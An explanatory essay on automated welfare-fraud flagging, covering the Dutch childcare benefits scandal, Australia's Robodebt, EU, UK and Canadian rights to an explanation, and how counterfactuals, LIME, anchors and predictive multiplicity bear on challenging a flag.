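Parents seeking compensation have had to prove their case again. The government introduced a flat payment of €30,000 for each recognised victim, which avoids calculating individual losses. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Those who lost more than €30,000, for example because they had to sell a home, must prove the rest in a further procedure, and many were still waiting.

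### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the income people had reported to it with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. This was a reasonable way to look for errors, but the two sets of records covered different periods. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, while the tax office generally had one total for the year or for a period of employment. When Centrelink had no fortnightly figures, it spread the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

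In a simplified example, a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and receives A$550 in benefit for each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
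| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The debt arises because averaging treats some of the wages from the months when she had a job as income in the months when she didn't. Averaging would be accurate for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal work. Centrelink could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

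Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff investigated discrepancies and could require employers to supply payroll records. Under the scheme, Centrelink left that work to the people it suspected, who had to find payslips or bank statements that might be several years old. If they did not reply, or confirmed their annual income without realising how Centrelink would use it, Centrelink could average that income to calculate a debt. But Centrelink was entitled to the money only if a debt existed, and an average did not prove that.

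Some people who appealed won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaging alone could not establish a debt and that Centrelink had to prove any debt it claimed, and he repeated this in later cases. The department did not appeal his decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level. Centrelink could therefore comply in one case and keep averaging in all the others, and people who received later letters had no way of learning that the argument had succeeded.

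The practice stopped only after two claimants went to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt, the government reduced it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato continued her case even after the government had dropped her debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that its demand was invalid because the decision-maker had no material that could show she owed the money. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

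The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The government refunded what people had paid and settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

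### What each person could have shown, and when

| | British parent who never boarded her flight | Dutch parent with a gap in her receipts | Australian casual worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she had to prove | That she lived in the UK | That she had paid the full cost of childcare | What she earned in each fortnight |
| Evidence she might have had | School letter, bank statements | Receipts for most of the cost | Old payslips or bank statements |
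| Evidence the authority had or could get | PAYE records, if she was an employee | Records from the childcare provider | Payroll records from her employer |
| When her evidence could succeed | Within weeks, but after payment had stopped | Often not until October 2019 | As soon as she found the payslips |

The British parent had the easiest case to make, because where a family lives leaves many traces. A telephone call was eventually enough. HMRC's worst mistake was stopping the money before it asked for evidence. The same evidence would have been far less of a burden to provide while she was still being paid.

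Better evidence would have helped the Dutch parent only if it covered the whole €200 shortfall. Otherwise, she needed a court to reject the rule, and that took years. An explanation of the risk model would have helped her even less, because it might have shown that her nationality raised her score but would not have reduced the shortfall.

The Australian worker could have disproved the calculation with payslips, if she had kept them. She could also have replied, from the first letter onwards, that an average does not prove what she earned in any particular fortnight. That answer needed no documents, but few people would have known to give it, and the department made it harder to discover by keeping quiet about its defeats in the tribunal.

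Older evidence is also harder to find. HMRC searched five years of travel in the first rollout, and Marks says HMRC is considering a longer period than it now uses, to make up for lower savings. A family that spent four months abroad in 2022 may no longer have its boarding passes. HMRC can avoid repeating the Australian problem by accepting evidence of where the family lives now and looking for records of older periods itself.

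## Legal rights to an explanation

To answer a flag, a person needs to know what counted against her. European law gives her some right to find out, but the extent of that right depends largely on whether a computer or an official made the decision that harmed her. If Ms Kerr lived in the European Union, she would start with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. It applies to both companies and public bodies, whether they use a simple points table or a trained model.

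### What the GDPR provides

| Provision | What it gives a flagged person | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of who is using her data and why | When an organisation collects data from her (13) or from somebody else (14) |
| Article 15, opening words | Access to the data held about her | On request |
| Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and its consequences | On request, at least for decisions under Article 22 |
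| Article 22(1) | Freedom from decisions that a computer takes alone | If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects |
| Article 22(3) | A human to intervene, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest | If a contract or her consent permits the automated decision |

The right of access is the most dependable of these because it applies whoever made the decision. Ms Kerr could use it to get the water reading, the vehicle entry and the mailing record, and to correct any that were wrong. She should already have been told about these records under Article 14, but that article makes an exception where a law expressly provides for an organisation to obtain the data, as laws on record linkage often do. Article 23 also allows governments to restrict all these rights by law for purposes including social security and crime detection. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate,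 and leave the essence of the right intact.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether any of this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the right did not exist. Articles 13 and 14 require information when an organisation collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it required only a general account of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. Huang and Grote cite other scholars who derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest.

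### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had to settle what counts as an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

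Article 22 applies when there is a decision, a computer makes it alone, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The score also affected the woman significantly, because a poor one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap, in which SCHUFA could refuse an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

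A fraud flag passes or fails this test according to what the agency does with it. If an authority in the EU stopped payments straight from a list, as HMRC did with Child Benefit in 2025, the flag would decide the outcome at least as firmly as a SCHUFA score does. (The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU.)

Ms Kerr would have a weaker argument if her agency only opened an enquiry. If most flags are wrong, a careful investigation would clear most of the people flagged, so the flag would be far from determining who loses benefit. It would determine who is investigated, and she would have to show that an investigation alone significantly affects a person. A letter with one question probably doesn't, but a home visit followed by months of enquiries might. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court held that a risk report significantly affected private life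 under the human rights convention, but it did not rule on Article 22.

According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. An agency could therefore try to avoid the ruling by showing that its officials often depart from the flag. The more carefully officials check flags, then, the less the agency has to explain about the model. This is tolerable for a claimant who loses her benefit, because the official can give reasons. But a claimant whom the official clears may never learn why the model flagged her, and it may flag her again next year for the same reason.

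The CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, but a national law can authorise them. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. Such a law must contain safeguards, which the court said include sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination, and the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to challenge the decision.

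### What the explanation must contain

The court addressed explanations 14 months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. The credit firm, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

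An Austrian court had found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When she tried to enforce that judgment, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm ought to disclose. He listed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. He added a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

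The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot give their view of a decision or contest it, as Article 22(3) allows, unless they understand the reasons for it. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could tell which of her data it had used and how. It could not meet this duty with a complex formula or a full account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, but complexity did not excuse it from explaining. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

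If a computer suspended Ms Kerr's benefit, the agency could probably comply in a few lines. It would tell her that it had counted low water use, a car at another address and a second adult's post, and that she would have stayed below the cut-off if any one of them had been absent. She could then send her brother's lease and the car's papers instead of guessing what was needed. Denmark's isolation forest would take more work to explain, but the authority could not refuse for that reason.

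Even if Article 22 did not apply, Ms Kerr could ask for the score. The CJEU said that the woman in Vienna could use the ordinary right of access to obtain the credit profile the firm had created, because data that an organisation generates about a person are also that person's personal data. By the same reasoning, a flag on Ms Kerr is her personal data, so she could request it and the linked records unless a national law restricted access.

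The ruling does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. In the Austrian case the explanation did not match the refusal, and a customer who receives only a short summary can seldom discover such a mismatch. The expert's list would have let the Austrian customer check, but it included other people's scores, and the firm claimed that its methods were a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the firm must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much she may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

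A benefit agency would more often refuse because disclosure might help fraudsters than because of trade secrecy, and it would need a law under Article 23 to support that refusal. The CJEU said that a member state cannot decide in advance how competing interests balance when EU law requires courts to weigh them case by case. This suggests that a blanket exemption for fraud models would be open to challenge, though the court was not considering the public interest in catching fraud.

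### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not fully automated. A person can use this right when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

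Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help Ms Kerr if an official visited her flat, found nothing conclusive and cut her benefit partly because of the flag. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply, since the official weighed the evidence. Article 86 would be less useful if the official found clear proof that she had a partner and relied only on that.

The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. Point 5(a) of the annex lists AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include fraud flagging under this point, although agencies might argue that a flag does none of these things. In one example, a system looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and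 flags some for investigation before a human case handler takes over. The Commission counts the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

Only point 5(b), on credit scoring, has an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank's fraud detector can therefore fall outside the high-risk category while a benefit agency's falls inside it. The draft also excludes tax remission, on the basis that it is not a benefit.

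Two limits could matter more to Ms Kerr. A flag from a high-risk system is not always a decision with significant effects, so she would face the same difficulty as under the GDPR if the agency had only opened an enquiry. The act also applies only to AI systems, which excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people. It would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, despite the harm that did. Ms Kerr might have a right under Article 86 if a computer learned the points for her indicators from past cases, but probably not if officials chose them by judgement.

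The article itself also contains exceptions. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

### When Article 86 applies

The start date is hard to state. An Austrian ministry's consumer manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the act through the AI Omnibus, published in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments postponed the rules on classifying and operating Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

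The amendments did not postpone Article 86. It applies from the general date of 2 August 2026 because its chapter has no start date of its own in the amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk are not in force until December 2027. The amended text does not settle whether the right covers those systems before then. An agency could say that there is nothing for it to cover yet. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read now.

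The act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the amendments as proposed. A claimant flagged in 2029 by a model from 2025 might therefore still have to rely on the GDPR.

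### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision about a contract even if a human could make it. An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, dropped this change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

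The proposal would also let organisations charge for excessive access requests or refuse them, as the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* notes. The Commission's text treats a request as abusive if the person makes it for purposes other than protecting her data. That could be a serious problem for someone like Ms Kerr, who would be making a request to win an appeal. Uber drivers have similarly used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), which reports on a trade union institute's study of the proposal.

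None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*. The existing articles and the two CJEU rulings apply until the institutions agree on a text.

### The UK and Canada

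The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions by computer alone on most legal grounds, but restrictions remain tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about any such decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

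These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves a hundred suspensions an hour without opening the files would probably not count as meaningfully involved. In applying this test, the act requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, which helps a claimant if the decision was based mainly on a score. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow the protection without a new act.

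The change matters less for benefits than for companies, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed computers to take benefit decisions. The barristers' magazine Counsel notes that benefits regulations also give claimants a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, whether an official or a computer made it. However, the explanation covers only the decision and not the flag, which nobody can appeal. This affects many people, because under the DWP's Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative a model scores every housing benefit recipient and local authorities receive a list of claimants to review.

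Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also lets public bodies keep fraud scores secret in some cases. They can withhold a classification assigned in a "risk assessment system" designed to catch tax evasion or unlawful claims for public money, to the extent that revealing it would stop the system working effectively. Ms Kerr could argue that her own score would reveal little about the system, but unlike the agency, she does not know how it works.

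Canada imposes a broader duty on its federal government. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, covers technology that assists officials' judgement as well as technology that replaces it, which avoids the European argument about whether a computer acted alone. When a department uses such a system and denies someone a benefit, it has to explain the system's role, the data and criteria, the output, and the main factors behind the decision. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, so a claimant cannot enforce it as she could a right under the GDPR. The duty also applies only when a decision affects her, so a person whom officials investigate and clear may learn nothing about the flag that prompted the investigation.

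### Why people might deserve an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People need to know the rules so they can plan ahead, and how officials applied them so they can object to mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people cannot easily leave, as with Ms Kerr, who has no other benefit agency to claim from.

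Huang and Grote describe several objections. Some philosophers accept the right but think self-advocacy alone is too narrow a basis for it. Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo doubt that most people know enough about statistics and the relevant field to use an explanation of a model. Their doubt is a good reason not to send Ms Kerr a list of regression coefficients, but a weaker reason not to tell her that the agency noticed a man's post, since she knows more about that than the agency does.

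### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and the reasons officials give may be incomplete or invented afterwards. If a court accepts "I thought the letters were for her partner" from an official, it seems unfair to demand every calculation from a computer.

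The objection works against demands for complete transparency, but the CJEU asked only for the data and principles behind a result, which is roughly what a conscientious official would give. A computer's errors can also affect more people than an official's. If an official has a mistaken theory about water bills, it affects only the cases she handles, but the same theory in a national model affects everyone with a low reading.

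The objection is stronger against a right to have flags explained. Agencies seldom explain why a human investigator chose someone, and some investigations begin with an anonymous tip. It would be strange if a claimant could demand reasons when a model selected her but not when a resentful neighbour did. But an agency could treat the two cases alike by explaining more in both. A sensible rule would make the right to an explanation depend on the harm. An agency that stopped someone's income would have to tell her what it held against her, whether the suspicion came from a model, an official or a neighbour, though it could still withhold the neighbour's name.

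### Whether explanations help fraudsters

One explanation reveals little about a model, but claimants can compare the explanations they receive. If tens of thousands of flagged people each received one, somebody could soon reconstruct much of the points table and post it online. An agency that owes explanations to everyone it flags should therefore assume that its indicators will become public.

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but this would show a dishonest claimant how to change it. If Ms Kerr really had a partner, she would learn that redirecting his letters was enough to bring her below the cut-off. The agency could instead tell her which facts it relied on and leave out the points and the cut-off. An honest claimant could still explain the post, the car and the water reading, but she would not know which mattered most, so she would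 have to answer all three.

An agency has a reason to wait until after a home visit to explain itself, because a warning could give a claimant's partner time to move his clothes out. By the time the agency stops her benefit, it can no longer argue that an explanation would spoil its investigation of her, only that it might help other people avoid being investigated. That risk has to be weighed against the harm to a family left without an income. An agency can reduce the risk by checking some claimants at random, since nobody can avoid a random check by learning the indicators.

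## What an explanation lets a person prove

Even if the agency explains to Ms Kerr how its model reached her score, she still has to turn the explanation into a reason for withdrawing the flag. Most explanation methods describe how a model behaves on one person's record and similar ones, which is weak evidence that the model is wrong about that person. She can seldom gather stronger evidence without the agency's help.

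### Three ways to explain a score

Three common methods work even if nobody can read the model, because they only change its inputs and record the outputs.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. If x is Ms Kerr's record and d̂(x) is the model's decision, the counterfactual is the closest record x′ for which d̂(x′) is different. The agency might tell her, "If your water use had been normal, we would not have flagged you." Which record is closest depends on how distance is measured. Removing the water reading changes her total least, from 12 to 9, but removing the car or the post would also clear her, and all three are equally close if distance is the number of inputs changed. Most software looks for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee the closest.

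LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The computer invents many records that differ slightly from Ms Kerr's, runs each one through the model and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(x) = w1 × water + w2 × car + w3 × post

The formula's weights are the explanation. A positive weight means that the input raises the model's estimate for households like hers. The formula only approximates the model, and the average squared gap between their estimates measures how badly it fits.

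An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the person meets, chosen so that similar records that also meet them rarely get a different decision. The share of those records that do get a different decision is δ, which is close to zero for a good anchor. Ms Kerr's anchor would contain all three indicators, because no two of them take her score above 10. If the agency's file also held her income but the model gave it no points, the anchor would leave income out.

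### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation that contradicts common sense can look like proof of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 German credit records and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also gave the size of the loan a positive weight for this applicant, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely. The researchers had deliberately let the model overfit its training data. It was correct on about 68 per cent of the test cases, while approving everybody would have been correct on about 70 per cent.

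They prove that even such a stark conflict establishes less than it seems to. Their standard is whether a decision is epistemically correct, meaning that the person's true data warrant it given the agency's threshold. An explanation of the model provides even less evidence about whether a decision is normatively correct, meaning that it matches the facts.

| Method | Expectation it can contradict | What a conflict proves, if the expectation is right |
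|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Two people with nearly identical records should get the same decision | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME, if the formula fits closely enough | An input should push the estimate in a particular direction | The model gives a wrong probability somewhere nearby, though perhaps no wrong decision |
| Anchor, if it overlaps enough with the expectation | Certain facts should be enough to settle the decision | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |

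One of their counterexamples shows why a nearby case with a different outcome does not prove that a refusal was wrong. In loan terms, suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is x, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender refuses her. Another applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, and the lender approves the loan. The first applicant can point to somebody almost identical who got the loan, and she is right that the model made a mistake. But both applicants are below 0.5, so the mistake was approving the second one. Similarly, if a household like Ms Kerr's was not flagged, it may be one the model should have flagged.

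This result is about proof, but evidence that falls short of proof can still count. If Ms Kerr and another person should get the same decision and do not, exactly one of the decisions is wrong, and with nothing else to go on, it is as likely to be hers as the other person's. However, any cut-off separates some people who are almost alike, so the agency can usually reply that the cut-off had to be somewhere. Ms Kerr would do better to use the counterfactual to work out what she has to rebut.

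### When the record is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that an input was wrong. Suppose, contrary to Ms Kerr's account so far, that the car in the vehicle register belongs to a namesake. Without the car's 4 points, her total falls from 12 to 8 and she is no longer flagged.

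The theorem behind this assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions when its data are right. If a person proves that her true data differ from the data on file, and the model gives a different decision on the true data, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The assumption helps her even though nobody outside the agency has checked the model, because the agency can reject it only by admitting that its model is unreliable.

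A correction helps only if it takes her below the cut-off. If she had a fourth indicator worth 3 points, her total would be 15, and removing the car would still leave her flagged at 11. To find out whether a correction matters, she needs what-if access, which is permission to run the model on altered inputs and see the result.

This argument would fail on the facts she first gave, because the register entry is accurate. She could call the input wrong only if the agency had defined the indicator as the place where she keeps the car. Even a successful correction would remove only the flag, and that would not help her if an official had since found a partner living in the flat.

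### When equally good models disagree

Anyone who trains a model makes choices that the data do not settle, such as how complex the model may be and which random numbers the computer starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally good overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

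Suppose the agency trains ten equally good models, and six flag Ms Kerr while four do not. Given her data and the threshold, only one decision is epistemically correct. If it is to flag her, four models are wrong, and if it is to leave her alone, six are wrong. At least four in ten are therefore wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a theorem about a model drawn at random from those that the same training process could have produced. If d is the epistemically correct decision and d̂ is the model's decision:

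P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

The smaller share among the ten models, 0.4, is an estimate of this lower bound. The theorem assumes her data are correct and the agency's model is one of these random draws, so the agency can rebut an argument based on it by giving a good reason for preferring its model. Small samples also tend to understate the bound. If the full range of models split evenly, the bound would be 0.5, but samples of ten would give about 0.38 on average.

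The figure of at least 40 per cent is the chance, before the agency settled on a model, that its training process would get Ms Kerr's case wrong. It is not the chance that her flag is wrong. The flag is wrong only if the correct decision was to leave her alone, and the theorem gives no probability for that. She can say that the agency's process gets her case wrong at least four times in ten, and that an equally defensible choice would have cleared her. This gives an official good reason not to rely on the flag, but it is not evidence about who lives in her flat.

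Models of similar accuracy can agree about most people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo trained 78 models of similar accuracy on records of past releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of these people, even though the models weighted the inputs quite differently. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cut-off.

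For those people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score any of the models gives. A person then counts as high-risk only if every model rates them high-risk. Compared with their basic models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders classed as high-risk from 43 to 28 per cent, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Under this rule, Ms Kerr's agency would drop the flag. The more models the agency trained, the more people it would clear, guilty and innocent, so the number of models would become a policy choice.

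All 78 models wrongly classed the remaining 28 per cent as high-risk. Models that learn from the same records can make the same mistakes, so a claimant may be innocent even if every model flags her.

An agency could also understate disagreement by training all its models on the same data. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested this with invented data in which half the cases were toss-ups between two outcomes. Ten thousand models trained on the same 8,000 records agreed far too often about the toss-ups. When 200 models were each trained on a different random sample of 800 of those records, they came much closer to the correct level of disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues' definition keeps the dataset fixed, so it would miss some of this disagreement.

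The result also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy, while Singh and Castillo's main results use a margin of one point. An agency could fairly object that a model ten points less accurate is not as good as its own.

### Facts the model never considered

A model's prediction about Ms Kerr can be wrong even if its data are correct and every comparable model gives the same result, because the model uses only a fixed list of facts. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact outside that list "overruling evidence" if including it reverses the decision. In their notation, the probability P(Y = 1 | X) given her features X is above the threshold τ, but P(Y = 1 | X, E), which also includes the new evidence E, is not.

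Her supposed partner is really her brother, and his lease could have this effect. Suppose again that 40 per cent of households with her readings contain an undeclared partner and that the threshold is 0.3. If claimants without a partner can produce such a lease five times as often as claimants with one, the odds that she has an undeclared partner fall from 2:3 to 2:15, a probability of about 12 per cent, which is well below the threshold.

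Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that using the extra facts will not increase the average number of wrong decisions if the agency has the best possible probability estimates both with and without those facts. This holds for a threshold of 0.5, at which a wrong flag and a missed case count equally. With a threshold of 0.3, using the extra facts can lead to more wrong decisions.

For example, suppose that 25 of 100 households contain a partner, but the agency cannot tell from its data which ones. Each household has a 25 per cent chance, which is below the agency's threshold of 30 per cent, so it flags nobody and misses 25 cases. New evidence then splits the households into 50 at 10 per cent and 50 at 40 per cent. The agency flags the second group, 30 of them wrongly, and misses 5 cases in the first, so its errors rise from 25 to 35. By the agency's own standards this is still an improvement,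 because its threshold treats a missed case as more than twice as bad as a wrong flag. But 30 innocent households are now under suspicion. Ms Kerr has a strong argument for making the agency consider her lease, but the same principle lets the agency look for more evidence against other people.

In practice, no model calculates how strong a lease is as evidence, so Ms Kerr has to persuade an official. The official also has to take into account that claimants choose what to submit. A dishonest claimant whose partner keeps a room elsewhere could produce a lease too. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such adversarial cases to future work.

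Ms Kerr has an advantage over the loan applicants because her evidence can settle the question. Theirs can only change the probability that they will repay, since nobody can observe today whether a borrower will repay next year.

### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote hold counterfactuals to an easier test, whether they give a person enough to start a review. Counterfactuals sometimes pass it. If changing only an applicant's race would turn a rejection into an interview, the applicant has grounds for complaint however accurate the model is. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside. If a Dutch parent could have changed only her nationality in the tax authority's model, she might have discovered the unlawful use of nationality long before the regulator did. Changing nationality alone would not reveal a model's reliance on a proxy for it, such as neighbourhood.

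Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because most decisions have many. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change might never mention race. Characteristics can also matter only in combination. For a woman who is not white, changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would have got her an interview. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

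Counterfactuals are less useful when a sound general pattern does not fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern may be real, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron. Ms Kerr needs no expertise to explain that she is out all day, but Yaojun can use the counterfactual only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

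A counterfactual is also an inefficient way to find a wrong record. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts, she will discover the error only if her counterfactual happens to include that figure. The bank could show her the file instead.

### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose their own counterfactuals and run several through the model. Case workers who know the law, the model and earlier disputes would help them decide what to ask. This would stop the institution from picking the explanation that suited it best.

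Stewart sets out a similar proposal. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then run 50 queries on the version of the model that decided their case. They would see the scores but not how the model produced them. If changing a detail that should not matter moved their score across the cut-off, they would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. In fraud detection, only licensed representatives would have access.

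The limit of 50 queries would not protect a points table, although Stewart expects it to stop people from mapping a model. If the model returns a score, a person can work out all the points with one query on the original record and one more for each yes-or-no indicator, so 50 queries are enough for 49 indicators. Ms Kerr would need four queries, and claimants could also pool their results.

Gaming does more harm when people can easily fake the indicators. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit knowledge of the indicators, so gaming can widen inequality. Model theft matters most to companies that sell scores, because a competitor could rebuild the product from its answers. A benefit agency has no competitors, although its software supplier may.

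Queries can also expose other people. Huang and Grote warn that a model's answers can reveal sensitive information, and that technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited. A claimant could enter what she knows about a neighbour to see whether the agency would suspect him. Correcting the car record is also risky, because the file might show Ms Kerr where her namesake lives. The agency could avoid that by asking whether she recognises the registration number, without showing her the address.

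Narrower access would avoid many of these problems. To show that a wrong record mattered, Ms Kerr only needs to know whether correcting it removes the flag. The agency could test only the corrections she has evidence for and answer yes or no, which would tell a fraudster little. But this would not let her test for discrimination, because that requires changing details about her that are correct. An independent representative could run those tests and disclose only the results that support a complaint.

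Organisations can also cheat by using software that recognises a test query and returns a harmless result, as in emissions-testing fraud. Stewart's remedies include unannounced tests by regulators and logs that record whether the system handles test queries differently from real cases.

### Models with thousands of inputs

With 3,000 inputs instead of three, 50 queries would test fewer than 2 per cent of them one at a time, and there would be about 4.5 million pairs to test. Correcting individual errors might also no longer change the decision. Suppose 400 facts about Ms Kerr each add one point and the cut-off is 380. If eight of them (2 per cent) are wrong, she could correct them all and still score 392. A list of her ten largest LIME weights would be accurate but almost useless, because each fact contributes only one four-hundredth of the total.

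She would do better to challenge whole sources. One wrong link can bring a namesake's entire record into her file, and if 30 of the 400 facts came from a single mistaken match, removing them would leave her with 370. With 12 linked datasets, she could test removing each one in 12 queries. The agency would first have to decide how the model should treat the missing data, since a gap can itself raise a score. Altered records can also describe implausible households, such as one where somebody's income doubles but everything that depends on it stays the same.

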